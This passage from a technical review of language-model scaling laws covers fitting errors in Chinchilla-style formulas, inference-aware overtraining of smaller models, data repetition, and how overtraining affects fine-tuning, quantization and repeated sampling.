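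The choice of model sizes can cause larger errors. Researchers have to pick the sizes before they know where the optimum is, so most of their models may be on one side of it. If they miss the optimum by the same factor at every compute budget, only the height of the fitted line is wrong, but if the miss grows with the budget, the exponent is wrong too.

Czech and colleagues estimated what this could cost for Llama 3 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. They extracted the points from Meta's published IsoFLOP curves, then applied Approach 2 and also fitted the loss formula directly. Approach 2 reproduced Meta's exponent for tokens, 0.537, but gave a token count about 60% higher than the direct fit did. Under that formula, the Approach 2 allocation wastes 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million.

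Most of the discrepancy came from IsoFLOP curves that were badly off-centre or too flat to show a clear minimum. With those curves removed, the two methods gave almost the same answer. Unequal exponents explained little of it, because α and β are almost equal in the Llama 3 data. In a simulation with those exponents and deliberately off-centre model sizes, the waste was only 0.2%.

The same comparison on Chinchilla's data gave an estimated waste of 38% of the budget before this filtering and 12.5% after it. These figures are hard to reconcile with the close agreement between Hoffmann's Approach 2 and the refitted formula, and they suggest that the result is sensitive to which points are included in the fit. In both cases, the waste is calculated from the fitted loss formula, and nobody trained a second Llama 3 405B with the other allocation to check it.

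Czech and colleagues instead propose fitting the loss formula directly in two stages. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so least squares finds the best values of those three exactly, and the optimizer has to search over only α and β instead of all five constants. In one of their examples, the condition number, which measures how unevenly the error responds to different constants, fell from 3.5 × 10^11 to about 11. This makes the optimizer much less likely to stop too early, which is what spoiled Hoffmann's fit.

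### Whether the formula has the right shape

Even a well-executed fit can use the wrong equation. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, compared the loss formula with two flexible methods, a small neural network and kernel regression, which predicts each loss from nearby points. They fitted each method to 80% of the replication's 240 runs and tested it on the rest, using 20 random splits. The flexible methods had about half the squared error of the loss formula on the held-out runs.

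They also fitted a separate curve of loss against tokens for each model size. The exponent for text mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the loss formula assumes a single β for all sizes. These curves fitted much better, but they have many more adjustable constants, so their better fit is weaker evidence than the tests on held-out runs.

The neural network fits better but hardly changes the recommended balance between model size and training data. It gave a = 0.48 and b = 0.50, compared with 0.51 and 0.49 from the loss formula. Barkeshli and colleagues recommend replacing the formula with flexible regression, which makes sense for predicting losses within the range of the fitted data. But developers mostly need predictions for compute budgets far outside that range, where a flexible method has no obvious advantage.

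### How data and training methods change the optimum

Other groups have found roughly equal scaling with their own models. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Google's work on PaLM 2 (2023) and a 2024 study by the Chinese company DeepSeek. But DeepSeek's researchers also found that the best ratio had fewer tokens per parameter when the text was of higher quality. The figure of 20 therefore applies to DeepMind's text and training set-up, and other developers have to measure their own ratio.

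Training text has improved a lot since then. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of text collections and training recipes dating from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given benchmark performance by a factor of 12, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

The training method can also change the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues used maximal update parameterization, which adjusts initial weights and learning rates to the model's width. They got a ≈ 0.42 and b ≈ 0.58, so the best number of tokens per parameter would rise with compute. They call this result preliminary, and their models had only two or four layers.

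Recent data from OpenAI may show the effect of such changes at the largest scale. In November 2026 the company published the losses of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. A standard scaling law would suggest a slowdown. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

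Better data or methods could explain the acceleration, but so could a sudden increase in compute. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years and then caught up, using two years of accumulated research and spare compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the acceleration is probably real but questions the measurement, because the code sample is small and OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

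METR's plot shows loss against release date rather than parameters, tokens or compute, so it cannot separate these explanations. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, also plotted his company's losses over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

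## Why developers train small models past the compute optimum

The Chinchilla rule minimises only the compute that training takes. At about 2N operations per token, against 6N for training, inference overtakes training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens. A developer who expects heavy use can save compute overall by overtraining a smaller model, which means giving it more text than is compute-optimal for its size. (Overtraining is different from overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text.)

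### Adding inference to the budget

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned Hoffmann's problem around. Instead of fixing the compute and minimising the loss, they fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that minimise total compute:

6ND + 2NI

Here I is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime. With the loss formula, the total is lowest where

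αA/N^α = βB/D^β × (1 + I/(3D))

If I is zero, the equation reduces to the Chinchilla condition. If the model will process three times as many tokens at inference as it trains on, the left side has to be twice the right, which requires a smaller model and more text. The equation has no convenient algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the formula predicts a loss of 1.974 for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows how much training text two smaller models would need to reach the same loss.

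| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Total after 10 trillion inference tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 810 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 |

The 35-billion-parameter model takes about 30% more compute to train, or 1.8 × 10^23 extra operations. It then saves 7 × 10^10 operations on every token it processes, so it makes up for the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. If lifetime demand is about 9.4 trillion tokens, it uses less total compute for training and inference than a model of any other size.

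The 20-billion-parameter model needs more than four times as much training text as the 35-billion-parameter one, and it would have to process about 39 trillion tokens at inference before its total compute for training and inference fell below the larger model's. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of training text would be enough, because the model-size term alone would keep the loss above the target.

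Sardana and colleagues recommend smaller, longer-trained models to anyone who expects about a billion requests or more. They assume 285 tokens per request, or about 285 billion tokens in total. That is far below the break-even point in the example, but the example halves the model, and a smaller reduction starts saving compute sooner. Weaker models also break even sooner because they take less compute to train. With 100 billion inference tokens, the better way to match a compute-optimal model with 7 billion parameters is to train one with 6 billion parameters on 18% more text.

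Counting operations also understates the price of inference. A model generates one token at a time, and the hardware may then run at about 1% of its peak speed, compared with 40–60% during training. Sardana and colleagues calculated that a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model serving 2 trillion tokens uses 1.3% more operations than the model of equal quality that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. They used the constants published by Hoffmann's team, so errors in that fit affect the exact savings.

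The method also requires developers to guess demand before they train. It assumes that models with the same loss attract the same demand, but a smaller model responds faster and may attract more.

### Whether small models keep improving

Hoffmann's runs rarely went above 100 tokens per parameter, so the formula might not hold at the higher ratios that are optimal under heavy inference demand. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. The loss was still falling at the highest ratios, and average scores on a broad set of benchmarks rose as the ratio increased. But only the 150-million-parameter model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, so the evidence for the most extreme ratios comes from a single very small model.

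The gains were also smaller than a standard fit would predict. A loss formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of further text. Including the longer runs flattened the curves, but no version of the formula fitted the 150-million-parameter model well. The 35-billion-parameter model in the example is at the edge of the range that Hoffmann's data covers. The 20-billion-parameter model is far outside that range and would probably need even more text than the table gives.

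### From LLaMA to SmolLM3

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's first LLaMA models, argued that when two models perform equally well, developers should choose the one that is cheaper to run, even if it costs more to train. Sardana and colleagues later formalised this argument. Under Hoffmann's rule, developers would train a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, but Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. Their 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor.

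The following table gives the ratios for some models whose parameters anyone can download.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the 20-to-1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 149 | 7 |
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 94 |
| Apertus 8B (2025) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 94 |
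| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 180 |

Within a model family, the smallest models are usually the most overtrained. The largest LLaMA model followed the Chinchilla rule almost exactly, and Llama 3 405B was trained on only about 39 tokens per parameter by the 6ND approximation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the smaller models in that family as using more compute in training to need less at inference.

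Some papers confuse a model's tokens per parameter with how many times it exceeds the Chinchilla ratio of about 20. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, put Llama 2 7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio. The model had 2 trillion training tokens for 7 billion parameters, which is about 290 tokens per parameter, or about 14 times the recommended ratio.

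The ratio is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Their compute depends on the active parameters, while their memory needs depend on the total. The 6ND estimate therefore fits tokens per active parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion for each token and trains on 10 trillion tokens has 1,000 tokens per active parameter but only 100 per total parameter. Neither ratio is directly comparable to 20, because Hoffmann's models used every parameter for every token.

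### Running short of text

Overtraining uses up text quickly. In the worked example, halving the model's size multiplies the text it needs by 2.6. A developer who runs out of new text has to repeat some of the old, and the loss formula treats repeated tokens as if they were new.

*Practical Scaling Laws* proposes a formula that separates the two. It lets D count every token the model processes, including repeats, and adds U for the number of unique tokens. The loss then depends on

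h = k₁/N^α + k₂/D^β + k₃N^γ/U^δ

where the k's are fitted constants. As h grows, the loss rises from E towards that of a model that has learned nothing. Repeating text shrinks the second term but not the third, so the loss levels off above E however long training continues. The third term grows with N, which means that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones.

The formula predicted held-out runs better than five alternatives in 16 of 18 tests. But three of the four experiments designed for it used images or physics simulations, and only one of the published sets of language-model runs included repeated text. The overall score is therefore limited evidence of how far developers can overtrain a language model on repeated text.

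### Harder to fine-tune

Developers usually fine-tune a model after its main training, for instance on conversations that teach it to follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its training. Before fine-tuning, the versions trained on more text always performed better. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It was roughly as good as the version trained on 1.5 trillion.

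The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. This is weak evidence that larger models avoid it, because OLMo-7B had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter by then, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and beyond some point the extra damage outweighs the benefit of training on more text.

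Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the harm from overtraining more to learning rate decay than to the amount of text. SmolLM3 trained at a constant learning rate for most of its run. Its sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the decay began, then rose steeply, and the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and most of their models had 1 to 3 billion parameters.

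An experiment by Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) supports this explanation. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, they trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with and without learning rate decay. Without decay, the 8-billion-parameter model had a 0.127 higher loss before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning its average benchmark score was 1.1 points above that of the best model with decay. The advantage was 0.3 points for the smaller model. Skipping decay also helped in an overtraining test with 2 trillion tokens.

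The learning rate schedule may not explain everything. Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and the ones trained on more text were still more fragile. But a longer run with the same schedule shape also spends more steps at low learning rates, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of the schedule from that of the extra text. A smaller learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage whichever is the cause, though Springer and colleagues found that limiting the changes too much stops the model from learning the new task.

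### More loss at lower precision

Developers often store each parameter in 3 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory and speed up inference. This rounding, called quantization, raises the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found across 465 training runs that the increase grew roughly as a power of the number of tokens per parameter, and exponentially as the number of bits fell. Training a heavily overtrained model on more text could therefore make its compressed version worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports a similar result from more than 1,500 compressed models. If both papers are right, overtraining undermines one of the main ways to reduce the cost of running a small model.

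Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute the cause. They compressed versions of several open models saved throughout training. In SmolLM3, the harm from rounding rose early in training, stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate began to decay. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model in separate runs of about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, each ending with a short learning-rate decay, and the harm was about the same in every run.

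They then repeated part of Kumar's experiment with this schedule. In the 160-million-parameter model, the harm stopped growing with the amount of training text, but it still grew slowly in a 70-million-parameter one. The learning-rate schedule therefore seems to account for most of the effect that Kumar and colleagues attributed to the amount of text. Rounding and fine-tuning both disturb the parameters, so it makes sense that the same schedule would make a model fragile to both.

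### Repeated sampling favours smaller models

Sardana's calculation assumes that a model answers each request once. Roberts and colleagues studied what happens when it can try several times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 65%. With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts.

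Roberts and colleagues added 21 overtrained models to the 85 that Porian and colleagues had trained for their study of Kaplan's results, for a total of 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. The team extended the loss formula with a term that shrinks as k grows, and also fitted a separate formula for accuracy. Under both formulas, the best models were far smaller and more overtrained than under the Chinchilla rule. When fitted only to the original 85 models, the loss formula predicted the results of the overtrained ones with an average error of 2.8%, and the accuracy formula with an average error of 8.4%.

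The direct comparison used eight simple tasks, with a budget of 2.56 × 10^19 operations for training and 2 × 10^9 per token for inference. The best overtrained model beat the best conventional one on all eight. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the inference budget allowed 27 attempts for a 37-million-parameter model and two for a 455-million-parameter model. The smaller model succeeded 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the larger one. By the 6ND count, the smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the larger one on about 21.

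Other comparisons were less balanced. On five of the tasks, the conventional model had 901 million parameters, which at this training budget meant only about 5 tokens per parameter and a single attempt. Some differences were also tiny in absolute terms, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on a set of easy science questions.

Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three of the tasks, and the best ratio moved back somewhat towards the Chinchilla rule, as Springer's results would suggest. The overtrained models still did best on all three. On SciQ, another set of science questions, a model with 84 million parameters scored 66.8%, while one with 347 million scored 57.6%.

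The measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so the advantage is useful only when there is a way to identify the correct answer, such as a test suite for a program. A user who needs one reliable answer gains much less from 27 attempts by a weak model. The study also provides little direct evidence about large models. Its forecasts go up to 10^25 operations, about 400,000 times the training budget of the direct comparison.
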